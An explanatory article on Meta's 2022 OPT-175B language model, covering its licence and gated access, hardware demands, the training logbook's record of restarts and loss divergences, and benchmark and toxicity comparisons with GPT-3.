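# Meta's OPT-175B language model: the 2022 release and its training logbook

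## What Meta released, to whom, and why

OPT, short for Open Pre-trained Transformer, is a family of language models that Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, released on 3 May 2022. The largest, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020 and offered only through a paid online interface. In *OPT*, the technical paper for the release, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they aimed to replicate GPT-3's size and performance so that outsiders would have a comparable model to study. Researchers could download the weights of the smaller models but had to apply for those of the largest. Meta also published the training code and a 114-page logbook that its engineers kept during the run.

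### Why an online interface was not enough

A language model predicts text. Software first splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until it has produced a sentence or a page. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, according to *OPT*, the OPT-66B entry on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *In the Name of Openness*, an essay by the Bentley University mathematician Giansiracusa (2022), compares a language model to a very fancy autocomplete.

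The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn a passage into those probabilities. They start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step to bring the predictions closer to real text. These numbers contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model, examine its internal computations, and change it.

Only OpenAI and Microsoft, which had signed an exclusive deal, could see GPT-3's weights. OpenAI's customers logged in, typed a prompt, and got text back, paying between a tenth of a cent and seven cents per thousand words. A researcher with only customer access could count how often the model produced a slur, but could not trace which part of the network produced it or change the weights to see whether the slurs stopped.

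The measurements of GPT-3 are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had to test its recognition of hate speech through OpenAI's interface, and they could not tell whether safety controls behind it had changed the scores. They also could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on MultiRC, a reading test.

OpenAI gave these reasons for the arrangement, which Giansiracusa quotes. Sales paid for its research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and keeping the model on its own machines let OpenAI cut off anyone who abused it.

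### The parts of the release

Meta attached different terms to different parts:

| Part | Who could get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, 125 million to 30 billion parameters | Anyone, from May 2022 | Noncommercial licence |
| OPT-66B | Anyone, probably from late June 2022 | Noncommercial licence |
| OPT-175B | Applicants whom Meta approved | Noncommercial licence |
| metaseq, the code for training and running the models | Anyone | Mostly the MIT licence, which allows commercial use |
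| Logbook | Anyone | Published alongside the code |
| Data sheet and model card | Anyone | Appendices to the paper |
| Training data | Nobody | Described, not distributed |

OPT-66B more likely came out in June 2022 than in May. Zhang and colleagues list it among the released models, but Meta AI's 3 May announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), said only that it would be released "soon". The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) gives the release date as 23 May. However, Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* is dated 23 June, and Hugging Face (2022) added its copy the next day.

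Meta trained the smaller models on the same data as OPT-175B and with similar settings, so that researchers could compare them and see the effect of size alone. The code, metaseq, had the loosest terms. Meta AI released most of it under the MIT licence, which allows companies to use it to train and sell their own models.

Meta did not release the training data. In their data sheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset, Zhang and colleagues answered "Not at this time" when asked whether Meta would distribute it. They described 800 gigabytes of text, or 180 billion tokens, from unpublished books, story-like web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and part of the Pile, a public collection. An outsider could gather the same public sources again, but would have to repeat Meta's filtering. The team removed near-duplicate documents and kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit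 thread, which cut the Reddit portion by about two thirds.

The data sheet also contradicts itself, stating in one place that some documents relate to people and in another that the dataset does not. The questions about notice and consent that follow the second answer are all marked "N/A", which is a poor answer for a corpus with so much Reddit content. The model card, a similar form for the model itself, is clearer. It states that Meta intended OPT-175B for research, especially on responsible AI, and that production use was out of scope.

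### The licence

Under Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), a licensee may copy, distribute and modify the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The licence prohibits military work, nuclear technology, surveillance (including research about it) and biometric processing. The same limits apply to "any data produced by the Software", so a company may not sell text that OPT generated or build a product from it. Any breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta may also end it at any time by giving notice. The text never mentions weights, which is odd for a model licence, so they must be treated as "software". Meta kept the wording and the same list of prohibitions in the *LLaMA License Agreement* for its next family of models.

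Despite its name, the agreement covers every OPT model. Meta's announcement and the model card both state this, but some coverage gave another impression. *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the smaller models as "freely available to anyone", and Weights & Biases called OPT-66B an "unrestricted download". The Decoder used similar words but correctly noted that nobody could use the models commercially. These reports were right that the smaller models needed no application.

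The confusion over licensing also affected people who wanted to use the models. A user pointed out in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*, that the site had labelled the 30-billion-parameter model with the permissive MIT licence, and the staff corrected the label. The licence text for the 13-billion-parameter model went up on Hugging Face on 16 May, thirteen days after the release.

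None of the OPT weights are open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition most programmers use, requires a licence to let anyone use the software for any purpose, including business. OPT's licence was deliberately more restrictive, and OPT-175B also required an application. Connor Leahy, a founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, which had published a 20-billion-parameter model that February, told IEEE Spectrum (*Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, 2022) that the release "falls short of truly open" for both reasons. It is more exact to say that the smaller OPT models had open weights, meaning that anyone could download them regardless of what the licence then allowed, and that OPT-175B had gated access, meaning that Meta chose who got it.

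### Applying for OPT-175B

Applicants requested access to the model through a form. Meta had said it would consider academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), it gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an address at a university or an industry laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Meta then checked each request by hand for consistency and accuracy. Those who passed received a download link and could run the model on their own machines.

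These criteria favoured people who already had a research career. They also gave no priority to applicants with an address at a charity or a government agency, although Meta's announcement had named both groups as eligible.

By 26 July 2022 more than 4,500 "individuals and institutions" had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 "entities" in 49 countries. These figures don't give an acceptance rate because their units differ. Ten people at one university might make ten requests, and Meta may have counted their university as one entity. Some requests were also presumably still pending, since Meta was admitting people gradually. Of the 668 entities, about 300 were universities and 80 were industry laboratories. Meta did not describe the remaining entities, which numbered nearly 290.

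Meta also listed eleven examples of what applicants wanted to do, including protein design, proofs in mathematical logic, quantum physics and translation for languages with little written material. Two of them, moderation of online platforms and bias analysis in survey research, relate to social harm. None is clearly a study of the model's own failings, which is striking given Meta's argument for the release. The list was a selection, so it may not represent what most applicants wanted to do.

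### Meta's argument and the replies to it

Zhang and colleagues argued that large language models produce toxic, biased and false text, and that finding and fixing these faults takes direct access to the models, which only a few rich laboratories had. They implied, more than stated, that this confined the work to the companies with the most to lose from bad findings. They also argued that the research community as a whole should define terms such as "harm" and "bias", and that it could do so only with models to examine. To justify publishing so much detail, Meta cited publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, and guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, had issued in March 2022.

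Meta also had an environmental argument for releasing the model, since any laboratory that reused it would avoid the emissions from training its own. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against a published estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. They acknowledged that including trial runs, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled their figure, and that nobody had standardised the accounting, so the one-seventh ratio that Meta advertised is rough.

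Meta wrote in the OPT paper that it still believed the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". The noncommercial licence was meant to give researchers time to measure the model's limits first.

Many researchers welcomed the release. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of how companies build language models, told MIT Technology Review, "I applaud the transparency here". The magazine's article, which Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, also quotes Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, who called the release "a great move". Slator's *Meta open sources its latest large language model* reported that Percy Liang of Stanford saw it as an "exciting step". Liang had some connection to the project, since the OPT paper thanks him for discussions of responsible release.

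A more practical problem was the hardware. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use OPT-175B, but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model". A short sum bears him out. Meta stored each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, so the weights alone take up

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 billion bytes, or 350 GB.

All of this has to fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, for the model to generate text at a reasonable speed. In its announcement, Meta said this required 16 of Nvidia's V100 chips. The larger version of the V100 holds 32 GB, so eleven would barely hold the weights. Sixteen hold 512 GB, which leaves about 160 GB for the intermediate results of the calculation. TechTalks' *Can large language models be democratized?* (2022) priced a machine with 16 of these chips at about $400,000.

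Retraining the model on new data is harder still, because the standard method, which Meta itself used, keeps two extra 4-byte numbers for every weight, which adds 1,400 GB. Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's AI laboratories, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers could build applications on "a relatively modest compute budget". That budget is modest compared with the 992 newer GPUs on which Meta trained OPT-175B, but hardly modest for a university group. At 2 bytes per weight, the 13-billion-parameter model needs 26 GB and fits on one V100, so the smaller models were probably the useful part of the release for most laboratories. TechTalks concluded more broadly that openness does not amount to democratisation when only wealthy companies can afford to train such systems and run them at scale.

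The safety of open release was a separate dispute. Giansiracusa sided with Meta, somewhat to his own surprise. He argued that nobody can keep a technology hidden forever, so it is better to study it and regulate it well. He also doubted that OpenAI's approach prevented much abuse, because its cheapest model already produced 10,000 words for a penny and catching bad actors among paying users is the same hard problem as moderating a social network. His argument about price is good, but it does not fully answer OpenAI's point about control. OpenAI can close an account, while Meta can end a licence but cannot delete the model from someone's computer.

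Meta screened every applicant for OPT-175B but let anyone download OPT-66B without screening, and it offered no evidence that the danger starts somewhere between those two sizes. This cutoff is hard to defend, especially since Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that sudden jumps in ability can occur in models far smaller than 175 billion parameters.

Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, suspected that the licence's restrictions "have less to do with potential damage than claimed", as UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* quotes him. He thought that a ban on commercial use might be the only way for a company to justify giving such a model away. He wanted commercial access to at least the smaller models, because real use exposes a model's practical limits. Pineau acknowledged that many groups inside Meta were interested in using OPT-175B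 commercially, and the licence binds only those who receive the model, not Meta. Neither fact proves Singh right, because a company can believe that a technology is not ready and also prefer that its rivals not profit from it.

Singh praised the training notes and the logbook, which he thought might be more useful to researchers than the model. Leahy called the logbook's release "unprecedented (to my knowledge) and very welcome". Companies usually described the finished model and left out the crashes, restarts and improvised repairs. Anyone could read about these in Meta's logbook, including researchers at the many laboratories that could not run OPT-175B.

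## The training run as the logbook records it

Meta gave about five engineers roughly three months and 1,000 GPUs to train OPT-175B. Their logbook is a working diary full of machine numbers and half-finished thoughts. Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, recounted it in chronological order at a machine-learning workshop in December 2022 and again at Stanford in March 2023. Teague took the minutes at the workshop, published as *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). The run numbers and settings below come from notes on those two talks, and the totals come from the OPT paper.

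### The starting position

The team rented 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips from a cloud company and had no infrastructure staff beyond that company's customer support. It calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days if nothing failed. (Teague mistakenly wrote 300 million.) That left about two months to choose the settings and test the code. Others helped along the way, which probably explains why *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post about the logbook, credits nine people with months of round-the-clock work.

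The team also faced financial pressure. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, quotes a logbook entry that puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. That is $60,000 a day, or about $2.44 per GPU per hour if the figure covers the whole cluster.

The dataset held only 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took about 1.7 passes through it. The team used small trial models to help clean it. They dropped some parts of the Pile that made training unstable in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In another trial, stray formatting characters were left in the text, and the model lowered its error by learning to predict them instead of learning language.

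### How 992 GPUs shared one model

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, about two million tokens for OPT-175B, and the software computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. A procedure called an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and the learning rate controls how far they move.

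The team used an optimizer called AdamW, a variant of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. With 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the averages, the sum is

175 billion × 12 bytes = 2,100 GB.

One A100 holds only 80 GB, so the team divided the model in two ways. Nvidia's Megatron software split each large matrix among eight GPUs, which processed the same text and combined their results. There were 124 of these groups, each processing different text. A full copy of the model in every group would still have needed about 260 GB per GPU, so Meta's Fully Sharded Data Parallel software spread the stored numbers across all the groups. Each GPU permanently kept only about 2 GB of them. It fetched the other slices of a layer just before it needed them and discarded them afterwards, which left most of its memory free for intermediate results.

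While training was running, each GPU reached up to 147 trillion operations a second, which Meta AI put at about 17 percent more than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. But all 992 GPUs had to finish each step together, so one broken GPU stopped the rest. The team learned to keep a few spares ready to swap in, and the 32 GPUs left over from the original 1,024 would fill four of the usual eight-GPU machines.

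### Ten false starts and run 11

Meta's engineers spent October 2021 on trial runs. The first used settings from other language-model groups in Meta's laboratory and gave disappointing results. The engineers then moved towards the settings published for GPT-3, changing several at a time and reversing many of the changes. Partway through, they found that a bug in the code that split the matrices across GPUs had wasted some of the earlier runs. In run 10 they doubled the batch size to four million tokens, saw no difference, and went back to two million.

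Run 11, in November, was the first serious attempt, based on the team's best guesses. It started with a learning rate of 0.0003, five times GPT-3's 0.00006, and became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the rate to a quarter of its original value, 0.000075. They also tightened gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down when its overall size exceeds a cap, by lowering the cap from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.0.

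As the trouble continued, the team tried skipping any batch that produced a large gradient, turned gradient clipping off and then back on, and lowered the learning rate to 0.00006. By the tenth relaunch, they were also changing the model's arithmetic. They replaced the GeLU activation function with the simpler ReLU because GeLU's formula contains a cube, and the cube of a large number can exceed what 16-bit arithmetic can hold. They split one multiplication into two smaller ones for the same reason. The run now kept going, but nobody could tell whether the model was learning.

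### Run 12

In mid-November the team gave up on run 11. The team still needed 33 days of computing, plus time to test the model before the end of the year, and had no good evidence that run 11's settings would ever work. For run 12, it copied the settings of GPT-3 and Nvidia's Megatron code as closely as it could, because others had already trained a large model that way. The exception was the learning rate, which peaked at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's peak.

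The first fifteen launches of run 12 mostly failed because of infrastructure problems. GPUs dropped out, jobs hung without an error message, and communication between machines broke down. One entry quoted in *Infrastructure and platforms for training* reads "We need to swap out 68." The engineers would pause the run, test the machines, remove the bad ones and resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training.

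Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware over two months, and more than 100 machines taken out of service. Their figure of 70 or more automatic restarts is less certain, because they inferred it from the difference between the machines removed and the manual restarts, which assumes roughly one bad machine per restart. If they removed several machines at some restarts, the true number was lower. If both counts are right, hardware problems caused nearly two restarts a day.

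From about the sixteenth launch, the training itself became the larger problem. The loss would diverge, climbing without coming back down. Lowering the gradient cap from 1.0 to 0.3 helped for a while. The engineers then tried to stop using the Adam optimizer, an effort Zhang called a "side quest" in her slides.

Adam changes each weight by

learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older method, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient and nothing else. The engineers tried to imitate SGD without writing new code. They set ε to 100, so large that v no longer mattered, multiplied the learning rate by 100 to cancel it out, and switched off the averaging in m. On paper this reduces Adam's formula to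 SGD's. In practice the averaging had stayed on, and six launches, 12.35 to 12.40, told them nothing. The next launch used real SGD, but a bug disabled weight decay, which pulls weights gently towards zero, and the learning rate was probably too low.

Zhang and colleagues described this episode in one line, saying that they switched to SGD, "optimization plateaued quickly", and they switched back. This one attempt was flawed and shows very little about whether SGD could have trained the model, although a reader of that line would conclude that it couldn't.

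The team returned to AdamW with launch 12.42. After that, when the loss diverged, they routinely restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

| Launch | Peak learning rate, in millionths |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | 120 |
| Before 12.42 | 90 |
| 12.42 | 60 |
| 12.44 | 54 |
| 12.46 | 40 |
| About 12.51 | Up to 60, then down to 45 |
| 12.53 | 30 |

The cut at 12.42 brought the learning rate to 60, GPT-3's value. The engineers had copied GPT-3 in most other respects but had started with a higher learning rate, which they then had to keep lowering. Starting at 60 might have avoided some of the trouble, but probably not all of it, because they later had to go lower still. The run ended in early January 2022 after 143,000 steps.

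The team also trained OPT-66B, which needed several restarts. According to Teague, Zhang said it was even less stable than OPT-175B.

### Anatomy of a divergence

The loss-scaling factor gave the engineers a warning when a run was in trouble. The team stored the gradients, like the weights, as 16-bit numbers to save memory and speed up training. In the format they used, the largest possible value is 65,504 and the smallest positive value is about 0.00000006. Many gradients are smaller than that, so the computer rounds them to zero and the corresponding weights stop changing.

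*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) proposed the remedy that OPT's engineers used. The software multiplies the loss by some factor before computing the gradients, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. It then divides the gradients by that factor before changing the weights. For example, a gradient of 0.000000015 would round to zero, but a factor of 8 raises it to 0.00000012, which the format can hold. In the paper's experiments, an image-recognition network trained in 16 bits diverged without scaling, and a factor of 8 was enough to match the accuracy of 32-bit training.

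A factor that is too large creates the opposite fault, since big gradients then overflow past 65,504 and become infinite. Applying an infinite gradient would ruin the weights. Most software therefore adjusts the factor as it goes. NVIDIA's *Train With Mixed Precision*, a guide for developers, gives a typical recipe:

1. Start with a large factor.
2. If any gradient overflows, skip that update and halve the factor.
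3. If 2,000 steps in a row pass without an overflow, double it.

In a healthy run, the factor gradually rises until the gradients overflow, drops by half and rises again. If the model becomes unstable and its gradients grow, they keep overflowing even as the factor falls. Ten overflows in a row reduce it from 1,024 to 1, and ten more reduce it to about 0.001. The software skips the update each time, so the weights don't change and the next batch runs through the same unstable model. Below 1, the factor shrinks the gradients instead of magnifying them, and more of the small ones round to zero. A factor near zero therefore meant that the gradients were too large for the format even without magnification, and that the model had more or less stopped learning.

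Zhang and colleagues saw the factor crash to zero and the outputs of the network's final layer spike around the same time as the loss diverged. They therefore looked for a restart checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1.0, and after which the final layer's outputs would shrink instead of growing without limit. Restarting from a later checkpoint would have lost less work, but that checkpoint might already have contained the fault.

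The factor was probably more a symptom than a cause. The engineers sometimes reset it to a healthy value and restarted, but this rescued only some runs.

According to Teague, Zhang regretted the choice of number format, and Teague recorded the team's failure to use bfloat16 as an oversight. Bfloat16 also takes 16 bits but gives up some precision to cover the same range as 32-bit numbers, so, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it needs no loss scaling. Using it would have removed the loss-scaling factor that crashed, but might not have removed the instability.

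OPT's engineers also kept the weights only in 16 bits, though they kept Adam's averages in 32. Narang and colleagues had advised keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, because a change about 2,000 times smaller than a weight can vanish when the two are added in 16 bits. Their Mandarin speech model did far worse without the second copy. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls training in this 16-bit format "simple and robust" with modern loss scaling, but its experiments include a model of 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of OPT-175B.

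### Time and carbon

Training took 4.3 × 10²³ operations by Meta's count. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives only 3.15 × 10²³. The difference is what one would expect if the GPUs calculated part of each step twice to save memory, a standard trick. At the best speed the team reached,

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (147 × 10¹² × 992) ≈ 2.95 million seconds, or about 34 days.

Training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days, though Zhang has also given the figure as 56 days. The shorter figure may leave out run 11, since counting back 56 days from the end leads to about 12 November, close to the start of run 12. The useful computing would have fitted into 54 to 61 percent of the time, depending on which figure is used. The other 22 to 29 days went on broken machines, steps that the team had to repeat after going back to a checkpoint, and hours when the GPUs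 ran below their best speed. At $2,500 an hour, those days cost between $1.3 million and $1.7 million.

The same gap affects Meta's claim that it developed OPT-175B with one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. That figure leaves out trial runs, smaller models and downtime, which would bring the total to nearly a third of the GPT-3 figure. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the GPT-3 estimate also includes OpenAI's failed runs.

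In 2023, Meta researchers recalculated the carbon footprint by assuming that 992 GPUs ran for 34 days at 400 watts each, plus 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. That gives 356 megawatt-hours. Using the emissions of the electricity grid that supplied OPT's data centre, they got 82 tons, close to Meta's original 75. The average for the United States gives 137 tons, about two-thirds more, so some of OPT's advantage over GPT-3 may come from the data centre's location. Newer chips helped too. In its announcement, Meta AI credited the saving to its software, while Zhang and colleagues also credited Nvidia's latest hardware.

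### What made the runs recover

The logbook is good evidence of what the team did but much weaker evidence of what worked. When a run recovered, the engineers had usually gone back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at the same time. They didn't have the time or GPUs to separate the two effects by restarting from the same checkpoint at both the old and new rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test their mid-run changes separately, and suspected that other teams leave such changes out of their papers for this reason. In a summary of her Stanford talk, printed in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), Zhang warned that the experiments would look "rather haphazard". The team settled most decisions by debate.

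Lowering the learning rate did help repeatedly, but Google's experience shows why restarting from an earlier checkpoint might have been enough in some cases. Google's researchers also saw loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text, and the spike did not return. The skipped text caused no spike when they fed it to the model at another point, so the spikes occurred only when particular text met a particular state of the model.

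Several of OPT's engineers, Zhang among them, later tried to explain that state in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), which attributed it to the Adam optimizer. In their account, the early layers of a large network learn their task well and then receive gradients smaller than ε. Adam's formula divides by √v + ε, so when ε is the larger term, the updates shrink almost to nothing and those layers barely change. Because of this, and because large batches average out the differences between texts, the layers' gradients stay much the same from one step to the next.

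This is dangerous because only ε is keeping the layer's steps small. Without it, if a weight's gradients all pointed the same way, the ratio m ÷ √v would settle at about ±0.92 however small the gradients were, and every weight in the layer would take a nearly full-sized step. When an unusual batch pushes the gradients above ε, the whole layer moves at once, in a direction that has little to do with lowering the loss. The loss rises, the next gradients are larger still, and the cycle repeats until the gradients vary too much to keep pointing the same way. Skipping the unusual batch prevents the cycle from starting.

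In Molybog and colleagues' own training runs, a model with 546 billion parameters had frequent spikes, one with 65 billion had moderate ones, and models with 30 billion and 7 billion had none. They found layers with the suspicious pattern of updates only in the two larger models. Their mathematics also implies that ordinary learning rates are far too high once the gradients agree in this way, which fits the OPT team's habit of lowering the rate.

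Molybog and colleagues' theory is a plausible explanation of OPT-175B's divergences, but nobody has shown that it is correct. They did not analyse the OPT run, and they could not say why the loss sometimes recovers and sometimes doesn't. They wrote that testing the theory would require comparable runs with another optimizer, such as SGD, an experiment the OPT team had attempted and botched. The theory also suggests that larger models should be less stable, but OPT-66B was less stable than OPT-175B. Differences in settings could explain this, but the two models trained on the same data.

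## How good and how safe the model was

Zhang and colleagues were roughly right to call OPT-175B "comparable to GPT-3" on the standard tests of 2022. The claim is weaker for everyday use, and it applies only to the 2020 version of GPT-3, because OpenAI had improved its models by the time outsiders tested OPT.

### Meta's comparison with GPT-3

Researchers tested these models by prompting them, without changing any weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first gives several solved examples for the model to follow. For multiple-choice questions, the software usually tries each answer after the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A later Meta paper, *OPT-IML* by Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), reports that OPT-175B's average on 14 tasks rose from 61.4 percent with no examples to 69.9 percent with up to 32.

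Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 language tasks, including school science questions, story endings and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. They copied GPT-3's prompts and compared their results mainly with OpenAI's published scores. With no examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. It did worse on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and on the reading test MultiRC. The paper counts three weaker tasks but names only these two, and the total comes to 16 only if there were two. On CB, BoolQ and WSC, the scores of both OPT and GPT-3 models varied erratically as the models grew. CB has only 56 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.8 points.

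The remaining task, WIC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OPT always beat GPT-3 on it. Zhang and colleagues left WIC and MultiRC out of their averages because WIC seemed to favour OPT unduly and MultiRC seemed to favour GPT-3. They could not reproduce OpenAI's MultiRC scores, and OpenAI's WIC scores looked doubtful for a test with only two possible answers. Leaving out both tasks seems fair, since each helped a different model.

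On the other 14 tasks, OPT's zero-shot average largely matched GPT-3's. With examples in the prompt, OPT lagged behind according to the paper's chart caption, but the two were "similar" according to the main text.

### Outside tests

The best independent evidence comes from Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 30 models the same simple prompts, usually with five examples, on 16 core tests, and counted how often each model beat the others. On accuracy, OPT-175B came fourth of the 28 models ranked, and Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold, came seventh. No model with downloadable weights did better than OPT-175B.

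A lead of three places is weak evidence, because small changes in a prompt can change scores a lot. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending to a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1 percent when the software tried each ending separately, but 30.2 percent, close to guessing, when the prompt listed all the endings as in a multiple-choice exam. Davinci's score on one question-answering test ranged from 0.376 to 0.636 depending on which five examples the prompt contained.

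*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on a multilingual model of 176 billion parameters, compares that model with OPT-175B on English tasks, using untuned prompts. OPT-175B was generally ahead when the prompt contained no examples, and BLOOM was level or ahead when it contained one. Both models scored near chance on most of the tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about either. The paper also reports that BLOOM was roughly level with Davinci and behind OPT, but these results are reprinted from HELM and are not new evidence.

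Iyer and colleagues list scores for OPT-175B and Davinci on three harder collections of tasks:

| Test | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 32.3 | 34.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning puzzles | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| RAFT, sorting real-world texts | 64.5 | 63.2 |

This is parity, but at a low level, since guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions would score 25.

### Cottier's second thoughts

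In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report, Ben Cottier called OPT-175B the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3 and rated it "equally good", though he estimated that its average accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower (90 percent confidence interval: 1 to 5 points). Readers objected that people who had used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Cottier replied that if he were starting again and rethinking his definition of success, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He said he had held on to the report for several months and missed important evidence in that time.

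The complaints deserve some weight, but they were mostly hearsay, and many of the people complaining may have been comparing OPT with a different version of GPT-3. By late 2022 OpenAI also offered text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions and won more than 90 percent of its comparisons in HELM. Cottier doubted that this mattered, because Meta had compared OPT with the original GPT-3's published scores. That makes Meta's comparison fair, but it doesn't show which model the practitioners were using.

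Prompt wording may also explain some of the disappointment. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, OPT-175B scored 67.0 percent with the prompts Meta had taken from GPT-3, but averaged 39.4 percent over several other wordings. Iyer and colleagues point out that OpenAI had refined its prompts to get the best results. An ordinary user would not have done so. Plain wording probably lowered davinci's scores too, since OPT still finished ahead of it with HELM's simple prompts.

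### Following instructions

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that OPT-175B handled direct instructions and questions badly. It tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out, as might be expected of a model trained only to predict what text comes next. It also repeated itself and got stuck in loops.

Meta's remedy was OPT-IML, released in December 2022. Iyer and colleagues continued training the 30-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models on about 1,500 tasks, each written as an instruction followed by the correct answer. The loss counted only the answer's tokens, so the models learned to respond to instructions rather than write more of them.

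On the 14 tasks mentioned earlier, tuning raised the larger model's zero-shot average from 61.4 to 68.2 percent. With up to 32 examples, the average rose only from 69.9 to 70.3 percent. Tuning therefore provided much the same benefit as the examples. The gains were larger on another collection of tasks with varied wording, where the zero-shot average rose from 40.6 to 65.7 percent. The tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 percent there, far above the untuned OPT-175B, a useful result for laboratories that could not run the larger model.

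A version of OPT-IML trained on all 1,991 of Meta's tasks scored 47.1 on MMLU with five examples, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 64.5. Even FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored higher than OPT-IML, at 54.9.

### Too little text for its size

Among the possible reasons for that gap, Iyer and colleagues listed the amount of text behind each model. OPT-175B trained on 300 billion tokens, or

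300 billion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 1.7 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, argued that large models needed far more training text. Its researchers trained over 400 models to find the best combination of model size and amount of text for a given amount of computing. They concluded that a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens. This means about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Earlier advice had favoured bigger models and less text because it relied on the early part of training runs.

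By this rule, a model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times what OPT-175B got. The rule also shows what Meta could have trained with the same computing. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with N parameters and 20N tokens would have to satisfy

6 × N × 20N = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion,

so N is about 51 billion, with about 1 trillion tokens. Such a model would probably have been better than OPT-175B. At 2 bytes per weight it would also have needed about 102 GB, which fits on four of the V100 chips that Meta recommended instead of 16. But Meta had only 180 billion tokens of text and would have had to collect more than five times as much.

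DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat both GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla and was trained with the same amount of computing.

GPT-3 had a similarly low ratio of training tokens to parameters, so undertraining doesn't explain why OPT might be worse. Meta couldn't have followed DeepMind's advice to train smaller models on more data, which was published in March 2022, two months after OPT's run ended. A smaller model would in any case have defeated the purpose of copying GPT-3.

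### Bias and toxicity

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with Davinci on several tests of harmful language:

| Test | Better score | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, no examples | Higher | .628 | .667 |
| Hate speech, one example | Higher | .616 | .713 |
| Hate speech, several examples, two possible answers | Higher | .354 | .759 |
| Hate speech, several examples, three possible answers | Higher | .672 | .812 |
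| CrowS-Pairs | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, combined score | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |

In the hate-speech test, models judged whether English statements were racist or sexist. Scores are F1, which reaches 1 only if the model catches every hateful statement and flags no others. OPT-175B scored higher than GPT-3 Davinci in every setting, but Davinci's .354 with solved examples is suspicious, because such examples should not make a capable model so much worse. The low score may reflect a problem with the prompt or OpenAI's service more than with GPT-3 itself.

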